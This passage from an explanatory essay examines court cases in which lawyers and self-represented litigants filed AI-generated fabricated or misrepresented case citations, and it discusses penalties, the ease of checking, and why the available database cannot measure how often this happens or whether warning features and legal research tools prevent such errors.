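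*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who, unlike lawyers, may not know how to look up a case. An analysis of 114 cases involving lawyers, published by Stanford CIS, found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. It happens in larger institutions too. A senior prosecutor in England cited a case that didn't exist, and *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that it came from an AI response during an internet search.

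An invented case is one of the easiest hallucinations to catch, since a lawyer only has to search for it in a legal database. The penalties for missing one can be severe. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes how a judge removed a lawyer from a lawsuit and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 after finding fictitious citations in three filings. If a lawyer thought a brief had a 1% chance of containing an invented case, and the penalty were $10,000, looking up the citations would save $100 on average, which is worth several minutes' work. A lawyer who weighs effort against benefit and still doesn't check must think the risk is much smaller, or not have considered it.

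Errors subtler than fabricated citations are probably more common than Charlotin's database suggests. In one entry, a lawyer's filing in a UK immigration case cited one fabricated case and misrepresented four real ones. A search is enough to find a fabricated case, but someone has to read the judgment to find a misrepresentation. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of error in the database up to December 2025, which may be partly because they are easy to detect.

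These cases show that people accept hallucinations and act on them even when the stakes are high and checking is easy. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many invented cases they removed before filing. The database also contains no examples of people rejecting correct citations, so it can't measure the downsides of greater caution.

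The cases provide even less evidence about transparency features. Most of the decisions up to December 2025 didn't identify the AI tool, let alone what it had displayed beside its answers. Even if they had, the database contains only failures, so it couldn't show how many errors a feature had prevented. If nearly all lawyers used a chatbot with a prominent warning, nearly all the cases would involve that warning, even if it had prevented nine errors out of ten.

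Tools with better sources might not have prevented the errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before answering, hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer may also check such a tool's answers less carefully than a general chatbot's because the tool seems more dependable. To find out whether these tools reduce errors in filings, researchers would need to compare filings written with different tools, including those without errors.
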